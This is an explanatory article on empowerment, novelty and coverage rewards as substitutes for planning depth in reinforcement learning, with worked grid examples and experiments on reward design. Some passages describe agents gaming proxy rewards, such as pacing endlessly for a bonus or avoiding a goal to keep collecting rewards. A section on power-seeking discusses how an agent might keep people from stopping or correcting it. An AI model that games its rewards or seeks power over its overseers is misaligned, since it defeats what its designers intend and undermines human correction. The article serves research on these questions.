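# Empowerment, novelty and coverage objectives as substitutes for lookahead in reinforcement learning

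## What do empowerment, novelty and coverage objectives replace?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave through trial-and-error interaction with a changing environment (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey). The agent receives numerical rewards for its actions. Usually these are task rewards, which express what the designer wants done, such as scoring points in a game or bringing a robot to its charger. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own experience or abilities, without reference to success at any task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines this strictly, allowing the computation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment.

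Empowerment objectives reward an agent for being in states where it could do many different things. Novelty objectives reward it for encountering things it has not encountered before, and coverage objectives reward it for spreading its visits over many states. Researchers use all three as substitutes for lookahead, which is harder to do.

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set out the usual vocabulary, which a corridor of five cells can illustrate. The agent starts in cell 2. Its state is the number of its cell, and its actions are a step left and a step right. Entering cell 1 gives a reward of 0.5, entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1, and either ends the episode (one run of the task). All other steps give no reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, for example "always go right". The discount factor is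 a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. At 0.9, a reward counts in full if it comes from the next action, but is multiplied by 0.9 if it comes from the second and by 0.81 if it comes from the third. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there on. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.5 and going right is worth 0.81, so right is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is better, because the reward in cell 5 shrinks to 0.25.

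### Lookahead and its cost

The agent can find the better direction through lookahead, which means working out the consequences of possible action sequences before acting. Planning depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. In the corridor, an agent with a planning depth of two finds the reward of 0.5 on the left and nothing on the right, so it goes left. Looking one step further corrects this mistake and takes little computation, since two actions make only eight three-step sequences.

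Lookahead is much harder in richer environments. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game that researchers often use to test exploration. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The game has 17 actions, so a plain search tree ten steps deep has about 2 trillion branches (17^10). A computer that checked a million branches a second would need 23 days to choose a single action. Even then, ten steps would not take the player very far, since the visible part of the map already extends four cells to either side.

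A plain tree search wastes most of that effort. Under Hafner's rules an action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it, so with an empty inventory all ten placing and crafting actions are equivalent to doing nothing. That leaves seven distinct actions, and as long as the inventory stays empty the tree has about 280 million branches instead of 2 trillion. Many of these branches also end in the same place, since ten steps across open ground can finish in at most 221 different cells. A planner that merges repeated states therefore searches far less than the full tree. But two states are seldom identical, because cows and zombies wander at random while the player walks, so a programmer or a learned model has to decide which differences to ignore.

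Randomness also adds branches, since each action can have many outcomes. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2002, draws a fixed number of random outcomes for each action and repeats this down to a fixed depth. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) explain in *Graph Sparse Sampling* that the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the state space but grows exponentially with depth, and that a planner with only a black-box simulator can't avoid this growth in the worst case. With 17 actions and five samples of each, every step multiplies the tree by 85. Monte Carlo tree search, a popular alternative, concentrates its samples on promising branches, but its worst case is also exponential.

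Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's own algorithm samples one set of possible next states and evaluates every candidate action against it, whereas a tree search would sample separate next states for each action. They prove that computation can then grow only polynomially with depth if, among other conditions, the shared sample overlaps well with the states each action would lead to. That condition is probably easier to meet in smooth physical motion than in a crafting game where one action yields a pickaxe and another yields nothing.

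The largest saving comes from stopping the search early and using an estimate of value where it stops. Suppose the corridor agent already knows that cell 3 is worth 0.9. One step of lookahead is then enough, because that value accounts for everything after the first step. A step right is worth 0.9 times 0.9, or 0.81, which is more than the 0.5 on the left. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a form of sparse sampling that uses such an estimate at each leaf of the tree and sets it to zero by default. With zeros at the leaves, the planner ignores anything beyond its planning depth.

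Much of modern reinforcement learning consists of learning these estimates from experience, but agents have to learn them from rewards, and some rewards are very hard to reach. In Crafter, a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. The furnace requires stone, and stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at a table. *SmartPlay* (2023) counts seven levels in the tree of Crafter's 22 achievements. A planted sapling yields a reward only hundreds of steps later. In Hafner's trials, random play collected wood in 24.4 per cent of episodes, made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3 per cent, and collected stone, iron and diamonds in 0.0 per cent. If only diamonds were rewarded, an agent starting from random play would receive zero reward for practically everything it tried, and its value estimates would stay at zero.

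Aubret and colleagues give the same diagnosis for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that gives a reward only when the player finds an object or reaches a room's exit. Designers can add rewards by hand to guide the player, but for navigation, a correct reward of this kind depends on the shortest path to the goal, and computing that path already solves the task.

### Three families of objective

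Designers therefore want a proxy, an easily computed quantity that an agent can pursue in place of long-run value. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) sort 24 intrinsic objectives into families named competency, curiosity and entropy. These correspond closely to empowerment, novelty and coverage, though some algorithms mix them.

An empowerment objective favors states from which the agent could do much. Klyubin and colleagues (2005) looked for a quantity that an organism could increase now, without reference to the distant future, and that would tend to keep it alive. They proposed control over what happens next, which information theory can measure in bits. Empowerment is high when the agent's choices lead to many different outcomes and each choice leads to its outcome reliably. In Belikov's example of a small grid, the central cell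 scores best because each of the four moves leads somewhere different. A patch of slippery ice can have just as many outcomes and still score badly, because the agent does not determine which one occurs. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for agents that learn skills, in which an empowered state is a good starting point for many skills.

Novelty objectives reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest count the visits to each state and give larger rewards for states visited less often. Others train a model to predict what the agent will observe and use the prediction error as the reward, on the assumption that errors are larger in unfamiliar states. With either method, the reward for a state should shrink as the state becomes familiar, so that the agent moves on. But prediction error may not shrink if the observations are random. In what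 researchers call the noisy-TV problem, the agent watches a television showing random static. The model never learns to predict the next picture, so the agent keeps receiving rewards for as long as it watches.

Coverage objectives depend on the overall distribution of the agent's visits. They reward the agent for reaching rarely visited regions, often by measuring the distance from a new state to its nearest neighbours among the states already seen. They overlap with count-based rewards, but unlike prediction-error rewards, they still reward visits to a region that the agent can already predict well, as long as it has rarely been there.

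The differences between these objectives are easiest to see when they run in the same environment. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a small grid with floor, walls, deadly lava and ice that sent the agent sliding at random. An agent rewarded for improving its own predictions explored the most, but often slid into the lava while trying to learn to predict its random slides on the ice. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed in its starting state for all 10,000 steps and never died. Its empowerment was calculated only one step ahead, and by that measure one stretch of open floor scores about the same as another, which probably explains why it didn't leave. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of places discovered to deaths.

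### Search saved and signals supplied

People use these proxies for two separate reasons, which the literature often fails to distinguish. The first is to reduce how much the agent has to search when it chooses an action. For example, the corridor agent, which has a planning depth of two, can be given a bonus of 0.8 whenever its lookahead ends in a cell that leaves both moves open. The bonus is worth about 0.65 after discounting, so the agent now goes right. From cell 3, the reward of 1 is within its planning depth, and the agent collects it. Here a crude preference for open options replaces a third step of lookahead. The result depends heavily on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 0.3, the agent still takes the reward of 0.5 on the left. With a bonus of 2, it moves back and forth in the middle of the corridor forever, because collecting either reward would end the episode and leave it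 no options.

A proxy saves computation only if it takes less computation than the search it replaces. Visit counts take little computation in a small environment. Measuring empowerment takes more, because working out what an agent could do from a state means examining what its possible behaviours would lead to, which is itself lookahead. Ji and colleagues point out that one has to solve this problem for one state and then for all the other states the agent might reach. An agent that uses a proxy can still take the long term into account. The policy in their method maximizes the discounted sum of future empowerment, so it may give up some control now to have more later.

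The other reason is that reinforcement learning works very well when rewards are dense, as Belikov notes, and an intrinsic reward is dense almost by construction. In a corridor of 500 cells with a prize at the far end, an agent that moves at random will take a very long time to find the prize, but one that gets a bonus for every new cell can start learning immediately. The designer can remove the bonus once the agent has found the prize and learned values from it. An agent that relies on the proxy in place of foresight at every decision would still need it.

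An agent can receive a dense reward signal and still learn the wrong behavior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action commits it for good to one of two modes, inspection or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm is ever going to ring, but a display then stays dark. Play keeps the display lit and responsive to button presses, according to a rule the agent already knows, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. Inspection is more informative, yet the policies that maximize a count-based novelty reward (over 64 steps or more), a reward for surprising observations or a long-run empowerment reward all choose play. In a separate example with three states, the policy that spreads its visits most evenly settles in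 a state that reveals nothing. These results rule out any general guarantee that maximizing a proxy achieves what the proxy stands for, but they concern ideal maximizers in worlds built to produce the failure, so they do not show how often it happens in practice.

### Power as a means and power as the reward

Empowerment sounds a lot like power, which connects it to a debate in AI safety. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the usual argument for worrying that AI systems will seek power. In the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2012, power would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to formalize this idea with theorems about which states leave the most options open. Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily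 pursue power just because it would be useful. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. He adds that an agent could pursue some power without pursuing anywhere near enough to disempower humanity.

Agents are usually thought to seek power as a means to their goals. A capable agent works out that control or resources would serve its goal, often far in the future, and acts accordingly. This seems to require the kind of lookahead that takes a lot of computation. A bounded agent is one whose planning, memory, model or learning falls short of the ideal because computation is limited, so the usual account suggests, reassuringly, that such an agent should be less likely to seek power.

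An agent rewarded for keeping its options open does not need to reason about what control is good for, because it is rewarded for control itself. Thorstad's gap between control being useful and an agent pursuing it therefore matters much less, since the designer has rewarded the pursuit directly. His point about degree still applies, because a reward for empowerment does not determine how much control the agent will gain or whom that will harm.

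Power-like behaviour is behaviour that increases an agent's control, resources or survival, whatever produced it. It can come from training on a task reward or on empowerment, and the game Crafter supplies examples of both. Hafner trained an agent on the game's task reward for 50 million steps, and it learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones to keep out the zombies that come at night. Ji and colleagues trained agents on empowerment with no task reward, in a faster version of the game called Craftax-Classic, and these agents also learned to build shelters at night and to make and use tools. They defined empowerment over the contents of the agent's inventory, so some of the agents' focus on materials came from the definition.

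Power over people is different because it means being able to decide what they can do, or to keep them from stopping or correcting the agent. Aubret and colleagues, drawing on Klyubin's group, suggest that empowerment could explain why an animal tries to dominate its pack and why people want status or money. An agent that walls itself in against zombies in Crafter does not test this conjecture, because the game has cows, zombies and skeletons but no people to have power over.

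## Can an added reward make up for a short planning depth?

The bonus of 0.8 in the corridor leads a short-sighted agent to the larger prize, so the designer benefits from rewarding open options even though she doesn't value them for their own sake. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues develop this idea by putting evolution in the designer's place. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but animals don't work out how each action will affect the number of their descendants. They find certain things rewarding from birth, including some with no immediate use. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues think animals probably have such drives because exploration and play helped their ancestors to reproduce.

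They turn this into an optimization problem, the optimal reward problem. Take an environment, an agent with a particular way of learning or planning, and a set of candidate reward functions. Give the agent one candidate, let it live out its life, and score the resulting history by the designer's own standard, which is fitness for an animal and total task reward for a machine. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected score. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives a formula that comes to

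R* = arg max E[U(h)], taken over all candidates R,

where h is the history that the agent produces when R guides it, and U(h) is the task reward in that history. If the task reward is itself a candidate, the optimal reward cannot do worse, because the designer could always have picked the task reward. It can do better only if the agent is somehow bad at maximizing the task reward.

The optimal reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's examples, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent learns by Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state and updates these estimates from experience. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If the agent lives for between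 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function makes worms very rewarding and punishes the agent for eating fish, because it would have too little time to benefit from fishing. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward function does the opposite. An agent with the designer's own values, plus whatever constant works best, should switch to fishing only if it lives for about 40,000 steps.

### A bird that cannot see far enough ahead

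The agent in that example is limited by its time to learn. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varies planning depth directly. The agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the three rows, so each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lies at one of the dead ends, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at random at one of the other two. The bird can move in four directions or eat, and it always sees where the worm is. The task reward is 1 whenever the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The bird learns what its actions do by counting their outcomes. It then looks ahead a fixed number of steps and assumes everything beyond them is worth zero.

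Suppose the bird has just eaten in the top corridor and the new worm is in the bottom one. The bird needs two moves to leave its corridor, two to go down, two to reach the worm and one to eat it. The reward comes one step later, in the state after eating, so the bird has to look eight steps ahead to find it. If the new worm is in the middle corridor, seven steps are enough. A bird with a planning depth of six can't find the reward in either case. All its actions look equally good, so it chooses at random until it comes within range.

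Sorg and colleagues added a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. If it took the action one step ago, c is 1 and the added reward is 0. After two steps the added reward is 0.5, and after ten it is 0.9. A bird that has just flown into a wall gets no added reward for immediately trying again, and a bird that keeps going back and forth in one corridor gets less than it would for going somewhere it hasn't been lately. The agent only needs to record when it last took each action in each state, and it doesn't update c while planning. The added reward contains no information about where the walls are or where worms appear.

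The researchers searched for the best weights on eating and on recency at every planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran the birds for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can affect what it does. At depth 8 or more, the task reward alone produces optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the recency reward helped greatly. In some cases, a bird with planning depth d and the recency reward did at least as well as a bird with depth d + 2 and only the task reward.

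With five actions, searching two steps deeper makes a plain search tree 25 times larger. Avoiding those steps saves much less for a planner that merges repeated states, since the grid has only nine cells. The experiment is better evidence that a crude habit can replace some lookahead than that it saves much computation. The replacement is also imperfect, since the recency reward keeps the bird moving but doesn't help it choose which corridor to try first.

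A reward for rarely visited states would probably have worked less well over 200,000 steps, because it would have faded while the worms kept moving and the bird's planning depth stayed the same. Sorg and colleagues point out that earlier work on added rewards mostly aimed to speed up the learning of a final behaviour. In their foraging worlds, however, a limited agent does best if it never stops exploring.

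### Unlimited planning with a poor model

In their second experiment, Sorg and colleagues removed the limit on planning depth and restricted what the bird could observe. The grid and the worms stayed the same, but the bird saw the worm only when both were in the same cell. It also did not remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. For comparison, they built an unbounded agent that kept track of where the worm might still be and planned accordingly.

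| Agent | Task reward per step | Steps per worm (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Unlimited depth, task reward only | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Unlimited depth, recency reward added | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird with unlimited planning depth and only the task reward did about 700 times worse than a bird that moved at random. Sorg explains that this bird tends to get stuck exploring the same location. Its model treats each observation as the complete state of the world, so it can predict food nearby even when the bird has just looked there and found none. More lookahead does not help, because the bird would still be planning with the same wrong model.

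The recency reward raised the bird's score to about 65 per cent of the unbounded agent's without correcting the model. The best weights were 0.989 for recency and 0.147 for eating. Sorg explains the imbalance by saying that the recency reward has to outweigh the agent's false expectation of food nearby as well as encourage exploration.

The kind of reward that helps depends on what is wrong with the agent. In the third experiment, the shortest route between two feeding places led through a dark room of two cells that the agent couldn't tell apart. With only the task reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other side, and it scored 0.0138 per step. With the best added reward, it took the long way around and scored 0.0895, almost as much as the best possible route outside the room (0.0903). This reward combined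 a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried with a heavy penalty (a weight of −0.963) for places where its model kept making errors. Curiosity rewards usually give a bonus for such errors instead. The error measure used here averages out to about zero where outcomes are random but the model has the probabilities right, so a noisy television would not raise it, though it would raise plain prediction error.

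These weights also worked in a second world, where a large fan blew the same kind of agent away from the food. Sorg and colleagues found that the weights from the dark room scored 0.0782 there, compared with 0.0806 for weights tuned for that world and 0.0335 for the task reward alone. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 gave good results in both worlds. But the two worlds are small and similar, and the researchers describe this as a preliminary illustration.

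### The cost of finding a good reward

To find these weights in the planning-depth experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated the whole agent in its environment for 10,000 steps with each of many combinations and kept the best. They repeated this search at every depth. A designer who can do this already has a good simulator and plenty of computation, which the bird lacks. The search makes sense if the agent will use the result for a long time, or if others bear the burden of searching, as an animal's ancestors did in Singh and colleagues' account.

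In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) asked whether searching for a better reward is still worthwhile when the search uses the agent's own computing time. They split the agent into an actor, which plans with whatever reward it receives, and a critic, which adjusts that reward while the agent is running and judges the results by the task reward. The two share processor time, so the more the critic spends on improving the reward, the less the actor has for planning.

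They tested this on a five-by-three foraging grid, with planning depths from 3 to 11. When the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, it did better with a learned reward and a shallower search. With more time, it did better planning more deeply without the critic, and at depth 11 the ordinary planner was optimal. The threshold depends on the researchers' code and hardware. The critic also had an advantage because one of its three available features was the distance to the food. The recency reward in the earlier experiments included no such information.

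The critic was also worth the computation time it used in some harder tasks. On a larger grid with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds when the planner had a correct model. When the planner had to learn the model, the agents with a critic did better at every setting tried, partly because the added rewards made them explore and so learn the model faster. In a task where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger, a critic that settled on a single reward for all states did badly. A critic that chose a reward to suit the current state did much better when time was short, in effect by setting subgoals that a weak planner could reach. But this critic also failed when the taxi's planner had to learn its model, possibly because the actor kept changing while the critic was learning about it.

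### Would an unbounded agent gain anything?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from an added reward, and Sorg states this as a fact in his thesis. It follows almost directly from their definition of an unbounded agent as one that uses whichever way of turning histories into actions earns the most task reward. If exploring or keeping options open earns more task reward, such an agent will do it without a bonus.

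Sorg and colleagues expect added rewards to help less as the set of available agents grows towards the unbounded set. This holds near the unbounded end of the range, but in their first experiment the gain from an added reward rose before it fell. A slightly better planner can gain more from an added reward than a very poor one, because pursuing any reward effectively takes some planning.

Planning depth alone doesn't make an agent unbounded. The bird in the second experiment could look ahead without limit and still gained more from the recency reward than from any of its other features. A real agent with a long planning depth will usually have an imperfect model too, so the conjecture does not imply that added rewards become useless once agents can plan far ahead. The distinction between planning far ahead and being unbounded also matters for predictions about power-seeking.

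### Shaping rewards

An added reward can distract an agent from its task, as the bonus of 2 did in the corridor. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of added reward in 1999 that avoids the problem for agents that maximize their full discounted return. As Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, restate it, the designer assigns every state s a number φ(s), its potential, which expresses how desirable the state is. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives an extra

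F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a sufficiently better state and loses when it moves back. Over a whole sequence of moves the potentials in between cancel out, and only those of the first and last states remain. The first is the same whatever the agent does, and discounting shrinks the last to nothing over a long enough run. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

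In the corridor, let φ be 2 in the three middle cells and 0 at both ends, where the episode stops. From cell 2, the value of going right and collecting the reward of 1 falls from 0.81 to −1.19, the value of going left falls from 0.5 to −1.5, and the value of pacing forever falls from 0 to −2. All three values drop by 2, so an agent that considers the entire future still goes right.

An agent with a planning depth of two does not reach the reward. From cell 3, moving right twice reaches it but totals −1.1, while moving right and then back totals only −0.38, so the agent paces back and forth. This happens because potential-based shaping affects a depth-limited planner exactly as a bonus at the end of its lookahead would, as Sorg proves. The two differ only by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every plan. The guarantee that shaping does no harm therefore applies to agents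 that maximize the full return, and a short-sighted agent can still get stuck.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally if the potential φ is the true value of each state under the best policy. Those values are 0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3, 1 in cell 4 and 0 at the ends. A step right from cell 2 now scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step left scores 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. In every state, the best move scores 0 and any other move scores minus the value it loses. Sorg points out that if a planner's only flaw is its short depth, no other added reward can do better than this one.

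For the foraging bird, these values would have made up for any planning depth from 1 to 7, once its model of the grid was accurate. The recency reward provides some of the same benefit without requiring the designer to solve the task first.

Perfect values are not always the best choice when the planner makes other errors. Sorg tested this on small mazes with pits, in which one move in five went wrong. The agent used sparse sampling with only two samples per action, so it often misjudged the risk of falling into a pit. With the true values at the end of its lookahead, it did better at a planning depth of 1 than at a depth of 3, because the deeper search added more sampling errors. Learned rewards for individual moves did better than learned end-of-search values at every depth Sorg tested. These rewards can correct errors anywhere along a path, whereas end-of-search values can only change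 the score of the final state.

Sorg found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a program cannot calculate the true values. Rewards for individual moves and values at the end of the search each used 64 weights, one for each square of the board. With a planning depth of 2, the rewards for individual moves did no better than the values at the end of the search, but with a depth of 16 they won more games. Both depended on who held which square, not on how many moves a player had available, so the experiment did not test keeping options open.

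### Shaping what the agent knows

A potential that depends only on the current state cannot express novelty, because whether a cell is new depends on where the agent has been. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the agent's entire history of states, actions and rewards. They treat learning as a decision problem in which the state includes everything the agent has found out so far. An ideal agent in this problem considers both the information and the reward that an action will bring.

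Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what its physical state would be worth to an ideal learner that had not yet learned anything. The value of information is how much the agent's knowledge adds to that. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it leaves less to search, but watching random static adds nothing if the agent can't use it to earn more reward. They classify count-based novelty rewards as signals of the value of information and empowerment as a signal of both. An added reward helps exploration when it matches these values and hinders it when it doesn't. This fits the second foraging experiment, where a corridor the bird has not visited lately is a good place to look for a worm.

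Lidayan and colleagues also prove that the harm from such a reward is limited if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. For any tolerance, however small, there is then a point in training after which any policy that maximizes the total shaped reward is within that tolerance of the best policy for the task. The proof sets no limit on how long it takes to reach that point. For example, the potential could be the number of different cells the agent has visited. The agent gets a bonus for each new cell, but it eventually runs out of new cells, and from then on no policy can gain anything from the bonus.

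They illustrate this difference with an agent that faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it would have without a bonus, then settled on the right one. When the agent instead received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others because doing so continued to earn the bonus.

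The result was less obvious in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to reach a flag on a hill. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. A reward for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the flag, since arriving would have ended the rewards. Using that distance as a potential removed this incentive but did not help the car learn, possibly because the car lost points every time it rolled back. The car learned to reach the flag sooner when the potential was the greatest distance it had reached so far in training (smoothed to even out lucky runs), and it did not give up task reward to collect the bonus.

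This kind of guarantee hardly helps the foraging bird. It applies to policies that maximize the total shaped reward, and the bird plans too shallowly to do that. It also requires that the bonus eventually stop mattering, but the bird needs its recency reward all its life. Sorg draws the same contrast with the 1999 form of shaping, which is meant to leave the best long-run behaviour unchanged. A bounded agent may do better with a reward that changes this behaviour, but then the designer has to test whether the agent still does what she wants.

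## What is empowerment, and what does it cost to compute exactly?

Sorg and colleagues had to tune their added rewards to each limited agent and its world. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* proposed a quantity with the same formula for every agent and every world. The motivation came from biology. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and natural selection corrects mistakes mainly through such deaths, in populations that are often remarkably small. The researchers doubted that this feedback could prepare animals for all the situations they meet. They wanted a more immediate signal that was local, meaning an animal could compute it without knowing the whole world, and universal, meaning it applied to every species.

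The idea of empowerment came from signals that work in particular cases, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a person's bank account. An increase in any of these lets the bacterium, chimpanzee or person do more. The same idea had already improved play in Othello, where strategists discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves available to a player.

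In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a corkscrew, which almost everyone would rather own than not, though few have worked out how their lives would differ without one. They reason that having options is a proxy for being prepared, which is itself a proxy for evolutionary fitness. They add that research had not yet established that evolution favours empowerment.

### Measuring control in bits

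Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's control by channel capacity, which in information theory is how much information a sender can get through to a receiver. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and its later state is the signal received. The agent has more control when its choice of actions can convey more about what it did to an observer who sees only where it ends up. Counting the available actions is a poorer measure, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

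For a state s and a horizon of n steps, empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all distributions p(a),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state after the last action and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the final state reveals about the sequence on average. It is the difference between two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

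Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and for k equally likely states it is log₂ k. H(S′ | s) is large when the agent could reach many different states. H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, accordingly describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability.

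Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv analysed an open grid in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so in two steps it can reach 13 unless a wall blocks it. The table compares this with three less favourable situations.

| Situation, two steps ahead | Variety, H(S′ given s) | Remaining uncertainty, H(S′ given A and s) | Empowerment |
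|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large grid, 13 reachable cells | 3.70 | 0 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner, 6 reachable cells | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 bits |
| Trap with no way out | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Wind that scatters the agent evenly over 13 cells, whatever it does | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 bits |

The wind is an extreme version of slippery ice and leaves the agent with as little control as the trap does. Empowerment is also zero after death, because a dead agent cannot affect anything. An agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore avoid dying if it can foresee the danger, even if the designer has set no penalty for death.

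The maximization matters because more action sequences lead to some cells than to others. Of the 25 two-step sequences on the open grid, five bring the agent back to its starting cell, but only one reaches the cell two steps to the north. If the agent chose among the sequences at random, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. If it instead favored sequences that lead to the rarer cells, it could make all 13 reachable cells equally likely and raise the mutual information to its maximum of 3.70 bits.

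This distribution only serves to measure the state. An agent that maximizes empowerment does not have to follow this distribution, and may stay in a place from which it could go almost anywhere. Empowerment in this original sense is potential empowerment, the control an agent could have from a state, whether or not it uses that control.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are random, finding the best distribution takes more work. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) identifies the difficulty: the overall probability of each outcome depends on the distribution that one is trying to find. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm deals with this by improving a guess repeatedly:

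1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate how likely each final state is overall, given these probabilities.
3. Score each sequence by how much its own outcomes differ from the overall ones. The score is D(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over the final states s′.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of its score, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2. Stop when they hardly change.

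Suppose an agent stands at a gap and can either stay or jump. Staying always works, but half of all jumps fail and leave the agent where it was. If the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, it ends up across the gap a quarter of the time. Staying then scores 0.415 and jumping scores 0.208, so the algorithm lowers the probability of a jump from 0.5 to 0.464. The next round lowers it to 0.441, and the probability eventually settles at 0.4. At that point both actions score 0.322, which is the agent's empowerment in bits. If jumps always worked, its empowerment would be 1 bit.

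The algorithm often needs only a few rounds. On the open grid without wind, the first update produces the best distribution. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports that it typically takes three or four rounds in a four-room grid, even with a very strict stopping rule. Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation because each round has to cover so many action sequences.

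### How the cost grows

With a horizon of ten steps, the agent on the open grid has 9,765,625 action sequences (5¹⁰) but can reach only 221 cells. If the world is deterministic and the agent has a correct model of it, the agent can count these cells without enumerating the sequences. It marks the cells it can reach in one step, then the cells it can reach from those, and so on. This takes 905 one-step predictions, five for each of the 181 cells within nine steps. The logarithm of the count, 7.79 bits, is the exact empowerment.

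Counting becomes harder when a state includes more than a position. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) built a block world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent could dig up blocks and place them elsewhere. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there were about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences. Salge and colleagues tried 1,000 random sequences for each state they measured and counted the different places where the agent ended up.

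This method can only underestimate empowerment, because it misses outcomes that few action sequences reach. Suppose 91 per cent of sequences lead to one outcome and 1 per cent lead to each of nine others. Sampling 100 sequences will then reveal about 6.7 of the ten outcomes on average, according to Salge and colleagues' formula. Salge and colleagues see an advantage in this bias, since the agent comes to prefer places where it can reach its options by several routes and will not lose them all if one route closes.

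Neither method works when actions have random results. A cell that the agent reaches only by luck should count less than one it can reach at will, so the calculation needs the probability of every outcome of every sequence. If each move on the open grid fails one time in ten, the order of the moves makes no difference, and the 9,765,625 sequences reduce to 1,001 combinations. But a few walls or patches of ice make the order matter. The full table then has up to 2.2 billion entries, one for each pair of a sequence and a cell, and Blahut-Arimoto has to go through it in every round. Each further step of horizon multiplies the number of sequences by five. The agent also needs a new table for every state it compares.

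Continuous movement makes empowerment harder to compute. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) studied a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart left or right, so a horizon of ten pushes has only 1,024 possible sequences. But tiny differences in the starting position can affect the result, so they simulated every sequence from 625 slightly different starting points. Measuring the empowerment of one state therefore took 640,000 runs.

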